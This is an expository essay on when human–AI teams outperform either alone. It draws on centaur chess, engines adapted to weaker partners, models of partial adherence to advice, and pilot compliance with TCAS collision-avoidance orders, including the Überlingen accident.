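If chess is a draw when both sides play well, a team that improved slightly on its engine would still draw nearly every game, so the draws don't show that people no longer add anything. The draws also come from matches between centaurs, so they don't compare centaurs with engines. In a 2017 freestyle tournament that included both, an engine called Zor came first and the best centaur came third. Kasparov said in the same year that a centaur with the right operator could still beat the strongest computers. One tournament can't settle whether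 he was right, but recent results that support him are hard to find.

Programs have also taken over the job of choosing between engines. Marginal Revolution describes a system built by Zahavy and colleagues that combined up to ten decision-making programs with different strategies, starting from DeepMind's AlphaZero. If one approach got stuck, the system switched to another. It played better than AlphaZero alone and was better at puzzles designed to confuse chess programs, so having diverse advisers was still useful even without a human to choose between them.

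### When a person's judgement helps and when it hurts

Similar changes may occur outside chess as AI improves. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who estimates an unknown quantity with help from an AI. Suppose she estimates a house's value from recent sales nearby, and the AI's estimate uses some of the same sales. If the two estimates agree, she may treat the AI's as independent confirmation, count the shared evidence twice, and become too confident. The paper calls this mistake "correlation neglect".

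The model measures accuracy by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the errors. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the person's own information, and τ_A that of the AI's. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The average squared errors are then:

- person alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)
- person advised by the AI: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

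The term 1/T is the error the advised person would have if the two sources were independent. The other term is the error added by their overlap, through both the lack of new information and the double counting.

Setting τ₀ and τ_H to 1 makes the pattern easy to see. The table shows which arrangement has the smallest error as the AI's precision rises:

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Advised person is best | AI alone is best |
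|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | never | below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 0.85 | below 1.00 | never | above 1.00 |

At an overlap of 0.67, the team is best only when the AI's strength is in a middle range. A weak AI adds too little to make up for the double counting, and a strong one does better without the person's adjustments. With these values, the same pattern holds for any overlap between 0.5 and 0.75. Above 0.75 the team is never best, while below 0.5 even a weak AI helps, so the team is best until the AI becomes too strong.

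The losses come entirely from how the person uses the advice. If she knew the overlap and allowed for it, the advice could never make her less accurate, and she would do at least as well as the AI alone. She could also match the AI by adopting its answer. In the model, however, she always mixes in her own estimate, which loses more accuracy as the AI improves. If the AI already uses everything she knows, the mixture is always worse than the AI's answer. Top-level chess may now be close to that situation, since the engine has the full position and calculates far more than the player.

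Amin and colleagues conclude that the AI alone will eventually do best unless people get better at using its advice. They assume that, as the AI improves, the overlap stays about the same, which is reasonable if newer systems draw on the same sources. An AI with access to new kinds of information could increase or reduce the overlap.

### Results across hundreds of experiments

Experiments with people show a pattern much like the model's. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

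On average, the teams did better than people alone by 0.64 but worse than the better of their two members by 0.23. They beat the better member by 0.46 when it was the human, but fell short of it by 0.54 when it was the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

An experiment that used the same design for several tasks illustrates the difference. The AI was right 73% of the time at both of the tasks below, but the people were much better at one of them:

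| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In the bird task, the AI made 27 errors in every 100 pictures, and participants must have corrected at least 17 of them. In the hotel task, participants replaced more of the AI's correct answers than its wrong ones, so they would have done better by accepting every answer. The explanation is a hypothesis, because the experiments did not separately measure how well people could recognise the AI's errors.

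Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with AI agents doing the searching, reading and data extraction. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Teams did better than people alone by 0.53 and worse than their best member by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, since few of the experiments also tested the AI by itself. (Trials with doctors are part of this literature and raise further questions of their own.)

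Such tests are rare in chess research too. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) reviewed 84 lines of chess research from 2023 to 2026. Only seven examined synergy between people and AI, and none of those seven involved language models.

Vaccaro and colleagues found better results, on both comparisons, when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. A plausible explanation is that in most decision tasks the AI has already produced a complete answer, so the human can add something only by changing it. When the work is divided, neither has to overrule the other. For example, a mathematician could suggest an approach to a problem and leave a stronger program to find the proof. If another program then checked every step, a bad suggestion would waste time but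 could not make the result wrong.

### Knowing where the adviser errs

When a human has the final say over a complete answer, a more accurate AI is harder to improve on by overruling it. If a question has two possible answers, such as whether a hotel review is fake, changing the AI's answer helps only when that answer is more likely wrong than right. An AI with 73% accuracy is wrong 27% of the time, so the human has to find cases where errors are nearly twice as common as usual. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the human has to find cases where errors are 50 times as common as usual. With more than two options, the requirement is stricter because the human's replacement may also be wrong.

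A general feeling that the advice is odd is very unlikely to be that accurate. Strong advice often looks odd to a weaker player, as AlphaGo's move 37 did. Overriding a much stronger adviser therefore improves results on average only when the operator knows something specific about where it errs, such as KataGo's trouble with closed loops in Go.

An operator who could never match the adviser's play can still gain this knowledge by watching its results. Shoresh and Loewenstein's trained manager learned this way, but it needed a very large number of games and still failed when the partners were too unequal. People usually see far fewer cases, and they have few mistakes to learn from when the adviser rarely errs. What they learn can also go out of date. Cramton and Stephen knew the habits of Fritz 8 and Shredder 8 well enough to beat grandmasters in 2005, but a player who overruled a modern engine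 based on that experience would probably lose.

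## Why the best move can be the wrong advice

A person who relays every move from a chess engine plays as well as the engine. But many people who consult one take a single recommendation and then play on alone. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) observes that these players often can't follow up on the recommended move.

Suppose an engine recommends sacrificing a knight, and the sacrifice wins by force if the player then finds four exact moves. A player with a 70% chance of finding each move will find all four only 0.7⁴ ≈ 24% of the time, and will usually just be down a knight otherwise. The same player might win 60% of the time with a quiet move that keeps a small advantage. The sacrifice is therefore bad advice for this player, even though it is the best move for anyone who can play the rest like an engine.

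Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, estimated how much precision engines' preferred lines demand. The model reduces each decision to a choice between the best move and the second best. If the best move is better by Δ, in hundredths of a pawn, the player finds it with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

where Δ₀ is smaller for stronger players. Barthelemy sets it at 100 for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 10 for experts. If the best move is better by half a pawn four times in a row, an expert finds all four 97% of the time, an intermediate player 29% and a beginner 15%.

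Barthelemy applied the formula to 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship, looking eight half-moves ahead (four by each side). At the average difficulty, a beginner would have between a 1 in 64 and a 1 in 128 chance of finding the best move every time.

Those odds overstate the practical problem, because a second-best move that is almost as good still counts as a failure in the formula. Players lose the most on average when the gap between the moves is large enough to matter but small enough to miss. Multiplying the gap by the chance of missing it gives the average loss, which peaks at a gap of about 1.3 × Δ₀. For a beginner, that gap is 1.3 pawns and the average loss is about 0.28 of a pawn per decision. For an expert, the gap is an eighth of a pawn and the loss is about 0.03. A line with several decisions where the gap is about a pawn is therefore easy for the expert but dangerous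 for the beginner.

### Engines built for a weaker partner

Hamade and colleagues set out to build strong chess engines whose moves a weaker partner can follow up well, a property they call skill-compatibility. They tested the engines in games between teams, each pairing a strong engine with Maia 1100. This version of the program Maia imitates people rated about 1100 on Lichess, who are stronger than only about a fifth of the players there.

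In one format, a coin flip before each turn decides which partner moves, and the partners cannot consult. A strong engine may start a brilliant attack and then have to leave the next move to Maia. In the other format, a popular variant called "hand and brain", the strong partner (the brain) names a type of piece, and the weak partner (the hand) chooses a move with a piece of that type. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that as the brain he often picks inferior moves because they suit a weaker hand better.

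The standard engine was Leela, at a setting that Hamade and colleagues estimate plays at about 3050, well above any human. They compared it with three engines adapted to Maia:

- The tree engine searches ahead as other engines do, but uses Maia's predictions and evaluations throughout. It contains no strong engine.
- The expector looks a very short way ahead. In the coin-flip format it considers the four possible results of the next two flips, predicts what each player would do, and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. In hand and brain it averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece.
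- The attuned engine is Leela with further training on games between teams of Leela and Maia, with a separate version for each format.

Each adapted engine and its Maia partner played at least 1,000 games against Leela and an identical Maia partner. The table gives their share of the points, with a draw counting as half a win, so evenly matched teams would score 50%. The last column shows how the same engines did against Leela in ordinary chess.

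| Strong partner | Coin flip | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | about 56% | 14% |
| Attuned | 55% | about 56% | 12.5% and 4.5% (two versions) |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three adapted engines were better partners for Maia than Leela was, although Leela beat them easily in ordinary chess. A team of two Maias lost heavily (last row), which rules out the simple explanation that a weak player does better with another weak player.

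The adapted engines' own moves were slightly worse. In the expector's coin-flip games, each move it made lowered its team's chance of winning by 1.37 percentage points on average, compared with 1.16 for Leela's moves. But Maia's moves lowered that chance by 3.37 points on the expector's team, compared with 4.21 on Leela's. So the expector's moves were 0.21 points worse than Leela's, but Maia's were 0.84 points better when it played on the expector's team.

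Some of that gain came from confusing the other team's Maia. To separate the two effects, Hamade and colleagues built one version of the expector designed only to trick the opposing weak player and another designed only to help its own. The tricking version scored 62.5% and the helping version 57%. An operator following advice usually has no weak opponent to confuse, so 57% is probably the better guide to how much this kind of adaptation could help.

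In hand and brain, the instruction also leaves part of the action open, because the brain names only the type of piece to move. With Leela as the brain, Maia played the move Leela had chosen only 64% of the time, compared with 76% when the tree engine was the brain. Leela's incomplete instructions were still better than none, since a Maia that chose all its own moves scored only 40% against Leela and Maia together.

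The tree engine seems to have won in this format by giving its opponents harder positions, even though Maia's moves were slightly worse on average than those Maia would have chosen freely.

### How well the partner has to be known

Hamade and colleagues checked what happened when an engine's partner differed from the one it was built to play with, but they did not test their engines with human partners.

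Engines adapted to Maia 1100 did worse with Maia 1900, a version that imitates stronger players, and several lost to Leela's team. Engines adapted to Maia 1900 still beat Leela's team when their partner was Maia 1100. Hamade and colleagues suspect that the engines built for the weaker partner took more risks to exploit weak play, and that these risks backfired when the stronger players did not fall for them.

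They also used models of 23 individual Lichess players as partners. The expector relied only on a general Maia model of about each player's rating, and its median score was 53.3%. Its team clearly beat Leela's with 18 of the 23 partners.

A partner with a different style caused more trouble. Hamade and colleagues weakened the engine Stockfish until it was about as strong as Maia 1100. The expector built for Maia scored only 44% with this partner, while one built for the weakened Stockfish scored 55%. An adviser therefore needs to know what kinds of mistakes its operator makes as well as how strong the operator is.

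### Tests with people

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, tested the same idea with human players. Suppose the adviser can choose one move and the player has to do the rest. A standard engine chooses the move with the highest Q\*(s, a), the expected result of making move a in position s if all later play is perfect. The adapted adviser chooses the move with the highest Q_H(s, a), the expected result if this particular human plays on. (The expert manager in Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulated team had the standard engine's problem.)

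To estimate Q_H, Narayanan and colleagues trained a neural network on 256 million positions from Lichess games, with the players' ratings and the game results. They then simulated the rest of the game from 500,000 positions. At every rating, replacing one move with the adapted choice produced better results than replacing it with Stockfish's choice. The advantage was just over 2 percentage points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 points for players rated 2400.

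Detecting such small differences in people could take tens of thousands of games, so for the human experiment the researchers picked positions where their model predicted that the adapted move would do at least 20 points better than Stockfish's. Twenty players from local chess clubs played a total of 600 games. Each game started just after a human move, Stockfish's move or the adapted move. The participant then played on against a program that imitated people of similar strength.

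Participants rated below 2000 did significantly better after the adapted move than after either of the other moves. In the weakest group, the adapted move beat Stockfish's by more than 35 points, much more than the model predicted. Players rated from 2000 to 2400 showed no difference, although the model had predicted one. The experiment shows that real players can do worse after a stronger move, but its large effects come from positions chosen to reveal them. The simulations suggest that a single hint in an ordinary position would gain a player 2 or 3 points at most.

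The participants also could not reject the advice, because the move was already on the board when they started. Their results show what happens when someone follows a recommendation and then loses contact with the adviser.

Stockfish's moves become better advice when the adviser chooses more of the player's moves. In simulations of whole games, the adapted adviser did better as long as it chose no more than about half of the moves for 800-rated players, or about 5% for 2400-rated players. Above those levels, Stockfish's moves won more often because Stockfish chose enough of the later moves to follow up on its earlier ones. An operator who will relay every move, as Aja Huang did for AlphaGo, should therefore be given the best move.

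Live advice can still cause confusion if it specifies only part of the action. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 people played hand and brain with a version of Maia rated 1500, choosing on each turn whether to be the hand or the brain. When the AI named the piece, one participant wondered whether there was "some deeper reasoning" behind the choice, and another reported second-guessing. One participant became convinced that the AI was playing badly on purpose. Some participants were stronger than the AI and so had reason to doubt it, but a player with a much stronger partner would have the same trouble guessing the plan from the name of a piece.

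### A misleading tip in a kitchen game

Advice can also fail when it gives only one piece of a good plan. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, studied this with a game in which players manage a virtual kitchen. Each burger needs chopping, cooking and plating, in that order, and the player assigns the tasks to workers who are fast at some and slow at others. The goal is to finish four burgers in as few steps as possible.

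More than 2,300 people played with one of several tips or with none. In the harder version, the chef left after two rounds, and players had only a sous-chef and a server. An algorithm searched for the tip that would most improve the outcome if people adopted it, and found "Server should cook twice". The server is a slow cook, but cooking twice frees the sous-chef for other work. Players who saw this tip averaged 37.1 steps in the final round, where the best possible result was 34. Of these players, 19% finished in 34 steps, compared with fewer than 1% in any other group.

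A simpler algorithm looked for actions that the optimal policy takes often, without considering how much they matter. It produced the tip "Sous-chef should plate twice". The optimal policy does include this, but players who saw the tip did worse than players who saw none. Plating comes near the end, when players can no longer save much time, and the tip doesn't help with cooking, which is the bottleneck.

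Players followed the algorithm's better tip less often than "Server should cook once", a tip that earlier participants had suggested. In the first two rounds, players had learned never to let the server cook, and the algorithm's tip contradicted that experience. More of them followed it as they played more rounds.

Bastani and colleagues' algorithm valued each action as if the player would play the rest of the game perfectly, an assumption that Narayanan and colleagues criticise. The algorithm still worked in this game, perhaps because its tip removed the main obstacle and players could work out much of the rest.

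### An operator who follows most of the advice

In the chess experiments, the operator follows one instruction and then stops. An operator who follows most instructions but sometimes falls back on habit can do even worse, because the lapse may come at any point. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show this with an example in which the operator follows the advice at each step with probability θ, the adherence level, and otherwise acts from habit. It has five states:

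- State 1 is the start. It pays nothing, and the operator can go from it to State 2 or State 3.
- State 2 pays 0.1 once and leads to State 4 or State 5.
- State 3 pays nothing. Both habit and the advice lead from it to State 4.
- State 4 pays 1 in every period, forever.
- State 5 pays −1 in every period, forever.

The operator habitually goes from State 1 to State 3 and then to State 4. The advice is to go through State 2 instead, collecting the extra 0.1 on the way to State 4. The danger is that an operator who falls back on habit at State 2 goes to State 5. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet compare State 2 to a new treatment that a doctor is not used to prescribing.

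Let the discount factor be 0.5, so a reward loses half its value for each period of delay. The rewards from state 4 start after two periods, so following habit is worth 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + … = 0.50. Following the advice perfectly adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, for a total of 0.55.

An operator who follows with probability θ has a chance 1 − θ of taking the habitual route. Otherwise they reach State 2, and then have a chance θ of going on to State 4 and a chance 1 − θ of ending up in State 5. Their expected return is

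(1 − θ) × 0.50 + θ × [0.05 + θ × 0.50 − (1 − θ) × 0.50] = 0.50 + θ(θ − 0.95)

| Share of advice followed (θ) | Expected return |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.25 | 0.325 |
| 0.50 | 0.275 |
| 0.75 | 0.350 |
| 0.90 | 0.455 |
| 0.95 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.550 |

An operator who follows 90% of the advice earns 0.455, less than someone who never hears it. The operator can carry out every step and the advice contains no error, but anyone who follows less than 95% of it would do better without it.

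Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that this loss can be arbitrarily large. For any θ strictly between 0 and 1 and any number M, there is a decision problem in which giving the operator the optimal policy as advice leaves them at least M worse off than following habit. The proof uses the same five states with a discount factor close to 1, so that the distant future counts almost as much as the present. At θ = 0.9, the loss is 0.045 with a discount factor of 0.5, about 17.6 with 0.99 and about 180 with 0.999.

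The theorem doesn't mean typical losses are huge. The reward from following habit also grows when the future counts for more, and in this example the loss at θ = 0.9 levels off at 18% of that reward.

Two larger examples in the paper show smaller losses. In the first, a machine gradually wears out and its owner decides when to repair it. If the owner's habit is never to repair it, advice designed for a perfect follower earns up to 13.3% less than advice designed for the owner's actual θ. The same advice is still the best when θ is at least 0.88. If the owner's habit is to repair the machine once it has broken, the largest loss is about 4%.

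The second example is a simplified medical problem with three possible doses. Advice that ignores partial adherence performs up to 6.5% worse if the operator's habit is always to give the low dose, and almost no worse if it is always to give the high dose. The operator's choice when departing from the advice can matter as much as how often they depart from it.

Following advice only some of the time can also help. If State 5 in the five-state example pays 3 per period instead of −1, the best route runs from State 1 through State 2 to State 5 and is worth 1.55. The habit never reaches State 2, and the advice is now flawed because it leads from State 2 to the less valuable State 4. An operator who follows the advice half the time sometimes enters State 2 as advised and then goes to State 5 out of habit. On average they earn 0.775, more than they would by always following the habit (0.50) or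 the advice (0.55).

This improvement is luck, since the operator doesn't know which half of the advice to ignore. It is also possible only because both policies are flawed, as no mixture could beat optimal advice.

These effects all depend on one decision changing the situation for the next. When the decisions are unrelated, as when someone checks a series of separate hotel reviews, a person who ignores a tenth of the advice loses about a tenth of its benefit. The best advice for each review is the same for any value of θ.

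### Adapting the advice to the operator

If the adviser knows θ and the operator's habits, it can compute the best advice for that operator. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet do this by replacing each possible recommendation with the mixture of actions it would produce and solving the new problem with standard methods. In the five-state example, the best advice for any operator with θ below 95% is to do what they already do.

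Advice computed in this way never leaves the operator worse off on average than habit would, and the expected result never falls as θ rises, so it is always worth persuading the operator to follow more of it. Persuasion can backfire when the advice is unadapted. In the five-state example, an operator who goes from ignoring the advice to following half of it loses almost half their return.

The adviser rarely knows θ exactly. Researchers can sometimes measure it from records, as they have for pilots with a collision-avoidance computer, but a record doesn't help when the advice matches the habit. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that an adviser who wants the best guaranteed result should plan for the lowest plausible value of θ. If θ could be anywhere from 0.85 to 1, recommending the habitual route gives 0.50 for certain, while recommending State 2 gives between 0.415 and 0.55.

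If the operator follows habit when given no advice, recommending what they would do anyway has the same effect as saying nothing. Staying silent can also save the operator's attention for cases where advice matters. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) describes an experiment on hiring decisions in which the algorithm could withhold a recommendation in some cases. Participants were often right to overrule the recommendations they received about engineering candidates, and well-designed recommendations let people and the algorithm together do better than either alone.

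Modeling behavior as a mixture of advice and habit is too simple for some operators. For example, a driver told to accelerate may do so less than instructed. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a more general model, in which P(a | r, x) is the probability that a person takes action a when given recommendation r in situation x. The adviser can then choose a recommendation based on the actions it is likely to produce. If a driver always goes 5 km/h faster than advised, the adviser can recommend 55 km/h to get the driver to go 60.

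In a warehouse study that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe, researchers applied this kind of adaptation to an algorithm that the retailer Alibaba used to recommend a box size for each order. Workers sometimes chose a different size. The researchers changed the recommendations for orders where they expected a worker to overrule the algorithm more than half the time. Overruling fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

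Another approach is to offer several acceptable actions and let the person choose. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tried this with 1,600 people in a wildfire-fighting game. An AI scored every burning tile on a map, and participants could put out only a tile whose score was close enough to the highest. A parameter ε set how close. At ε = 0 participants could pick only the AI's first choice, so they were essentially just carrying out its decision, and at ε = 1 they could pick any burning tile.

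At the best setting, participants did about 30% better than people playing unaided and over 2% better than the AI alone. They didn't have to decide when to trust the AI, because it offered only options it rated fairly highly. They also couldn't overrule it, so the system had more control than an adviser normally does. The researchers found the best setting by comparing how people performed at different values of ε, and a new task would need its own trials.

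### What adapted advice costs

To adapt its advice to a person, the adviser has to predict what that person will do, which takes data it would not need to solve the task itself. Chess is unusually well suited to such prediction. Narayanan and colleagues drew on a public database of more than 7.5 billion games, and programs that predict human moves have improved quickly. *Chessformer* (2026) describes one of the latest, Maia-3.

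Carlson (2026) reports in *Matilda* that Maia-3's first guess matches 62% to 63% of moves by Lichess players rated 2500 to 2800. For players above 3000, Carlson raised the figure from 61% to 68% by adding analysis from a search-based chess engine and a short numerical profile of each player's style. Predicting an individual's moves used to require at least 5,000 of that person's games, but one recent method needs about 20.

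An adviser only needs reasonable probabilities for what the player might do, so it can work with predictions that are often wrong about the exact move. Even these probabilities are hard to get for most activities, because nobody has, for example, thousands of records of one person negotiating the purchase of a house.

Adapted advice is also worse than the best advice for anyone who could have followed the best advice. In the five-state example, an operator who would have followed it perfectly loses 0.05 if the adviser recommends the habitual route to be safe. Operators also lose out if they improve while the adviser still relies on an old model of them. In the kitchen game, people who saw the good tip went on to find further improvements themselves, so a model of how they played in the first round would soon have been out of date.

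An operator may also find adapted advice harder to check. If a player compares the quiet move with a second engine's choice, the quiet move will look like a mistake, and the player can't easily tell whether the adviser was adapting to the player's limits or was wrong.

The adviser could avoid some of these problems by describing the choice. Barthelemy recommends that engines report both how good a line is and how hard it is to play. In the knight sacrifice example, the adviser could tell the player that the sacrifice wins if they take advice on each of the next four moves, and that otherwise they should play the quiet move. The player probably knows better than the adviser whether they will take that advice.

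## Pilots and the collision-avoidance computer

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an onboard computer that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets dangerously close. Pilots must follow its advice within seconds. TCAS applies fixed rules and can't do most of what a pilot does, but it is better than a pilot at this one task. Its instructions are simple, and pilots train to obey them. Radar records what the aircraft do next, and researchers have used these records to measure how faithfully pilots follow the instructions over a large part of Europe.

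### From warning to order

The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident study by the US aviation regulator, explains how the system works. TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, and their transponders reply. From the replies it works out each aircraft's distance, direction, altitude and closing speed, predicts the closest point of approach, and calculates the time remaining. Above 20,000 feet, an encounter then goes as follows:

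1. About 48 seconds before the closest approach, the crew hear "traffic, traffic". They should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet, because the display is not precise enough and the other crew would not know what they were doing.
2. At 35 seconds, if the aircraft may pass too close vertically, TCAS issues an order such as "climb, climb". If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate, so that one crew climbs while the other descends.
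3. TCAS keeps checking whether the manoeuvre is working. It can tell the crew to climb or descend faster, reverse the direction, or relax the order once the aircraft are far enough apart.

The order is officially called a "resolution advisory", but regulations require crews to respond at once, without asking the air traffic controller first. The standard response is to start the manoeuvre within five seconds and reach a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute soon after. US crews may decline if they believe that obeying would endanger the flight, or if they can definitely see the other aircraft and stay clear of it. OPSGROUP, which writes for flight crews, describes the first warning as the time to make decisions. Once the order comes, there is too little time to make them well, and the safest choice is to follow it.

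### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were both flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic while a colleague rested. He was moving between two workstations to deal with a late arrival at another airport. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict warning and the main telephone system, so a German controller who saw the danger could not reach him.

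Both crews heard the "traffic" warning 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the controller told the Tupolev crew to descend, and the captain began to do so. After another seven seconds, TCAS instructed the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend.

The Boeing's crew obeyed the computer. On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that it said "climb", but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his instruction and mentioned traffic to their right, although the Boeing was approaching from the left. TCAS then ordered a faster descent for the Boeing and a faster climb for the Tupolev. When the Boeing's crew reported their descent, the controller was busy at the other workstation. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

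The crews would probably have avoided the collision if both had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. The controller had not told the Boeing to descend, and if it had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If the Tupolev had climbed as TCAS instructed while the Boeing descended, the gap would have been larger. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS faithfully and still died, because the TCAS plan required both crews to follow it and the Tupolev's crew did not.

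The Tupolev's crew had reason to think they were doing the right thing. According to the FAA, their flight manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control, although it also said to follow TCAS when the two conflicted. The Boeing operator's manual clearly told the crew to obey TCAS. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, lists the incomplete and partly contradictory regulations among the causes.

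The rule is now clearer. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, says TCAS orders take precedence over everything except dangers such as hitting the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, written for pilots, adds that the United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO, now agrees that TCAS orders take precedence over the controller's. The investigators reasoned that TCAS issues an order only when other safeguards have failed, and that checking with the controller could use up the time needed to escape. Because regulators have decided in advance which adviser to follow, pilots don't have to judge which is better during the emergency.

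### How often pilots follow the orders

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) measured pilot compliance for Eurocontrol in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*. They used 12 months of radar recordings from the busy airspace of western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. When TCAS issues an order, the aircraft also transmits it to the radar station, so the researchers could compare each order with what the aircraft did.

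Michalski and Drozdowski found 1,256 first orders, about one per 7,000 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one every ten years. They then excluded orders that lasted less than 8 seconds, which left 1,176. Of these, 144 told the crew only to avoid certain vertical speeds. The radar messages didn't give those speeds, so they could score only the other 1,032.

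Michalski and Drozdowski first compared the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with thresholds from *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories*, which IATA, the airlines' trade association, wrote with Eurocontrol. After experts questioned the results, they added a second method that accounts for the aircraft's motion when the order came. Under this method, the pilot has five seconds to react and should then accelerate the aircraft vertically at a quarter of gravity.

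| Response after 8 seconds | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | not separated | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 4% |

Under the first method, about a third of responses went the wrong way, but the second found almost none. To see why, suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS orders it to level off. Its pilot takes the allowed five seconds to react, then slows the climb by about 483 feet per minute each second. After 8 seconds, the aircraft is still climbing at

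2,100 − 3 × 483 ≈ 650 feet per minute.

The first method can count this as an opposite response, because the aircraft is climbing when it should not be. The second counts it as following, because the pilot has changed the vertical speed as fast as expected. Many of the apparent errors disappear when pilots have more time. Among orders that lasted at least 12 seconds, the first method's share of correct responses rises to 55% and its share of opposite responses falls to 17%.

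The first method's results were published earlier and caused alarm. *TCAS Needs Your Help!* (2020), a joint statement by the international federations of pilots and controllers (IFALPA and IFATCA), warned that 34% of pilots had manoeuvred in the opposite direction. Most of them were probably responding correctly but had not yet finished responding. Michalski and Drozdowski also suspect that the first method counts too many opposite responses, but say that only data recorded on board could settle which method is better.

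Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* gives a higher figure, citing an earlier edition of the same Eurocontrol study, from April 2021, in which crews responded correctly in 58.7% of cases. Airbus appears to have used the second method and counted only airlines and cargo carriers. Together these followed 468 of 798 orders, which matches Airbus's figure to within rounding, and their results also match its other percentages. Leaving out the other operators raises the average, because business jets followed only 40% of their orders and military and other aircraft 41%.

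### Slow responses and missing ones

These results give a rough idea of the adherence level θ, but a pilot who climbs too slowly has neither followed the order nor fallen back on habit. A weak response can still keep most of the benefit. In an example from the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, a 2011 simulation study for the European Union's air traffic research programme, one aircraft is level and another climbs towards it without following its own orders. If the first aircraft climbs at the full rate, they pass 600 feet apart vertically. If it can climb at only 1,000 feet per minute, the gap is 500 feet, and if it doesn't climb, they are at the same height.

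After 8 seconds, 35 of the 148 crews told to climb had not responded. By 12 seconds, the order had ended for 13 of them, 20 still had not responded, and two had moved the wrong way. Business jets and military or other aircraft received only 44 of the climb orders but accounted for 21 of the 35 crews that had not responded by 8 seconds.

The type of order also made a big difference. By the second method, pilots followed more than 60% of orders to level off but only 31% of orders to climb or descend. Thirty-eight aircraft were flying level when TCAS ordered a climb or descent. Pilots followed the order correctly in two of them and did not respond in 24. The numbers are small, but pilots seem much more willing to stop a climb or descent than to leave an altitude they have been told to hold.

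Failing to respond probably has serious consequences. Michalski and Drozdowski looked separately at encounters in which the aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. The two crews that followed an order to climb had an average vertical separation of 625 feet, compared with 297 feet for the 17 that did not respond. One of those 17 passed only 24 feet above or below the other aircraft. Two crews are too few for a reliable comparison, but the results for orders to descend show the same pattern.

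The radar data have other limits. The tracking system updates every four seconds, so the time of each order is uncertain by about half the 8-second test period. Its software also estimates vertical speeds, sometimes inaccurately. Recordings from the aircraft would be better, but Michalski and Drozdowski say they are rarely available, for logistical, commercial and legal reasons.

Crews can't follow TCAS orders when the system is set to give only warnings. In a separate two-week sample of 122,068 airline flights, 696 spent at least five minutes above about 10,000 feet with this setting. Michalski and Drozdowski think most of those crews had selected the wrong mode, though some aircraft probably had faulty equipment.

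### Why trained pilots don't obey

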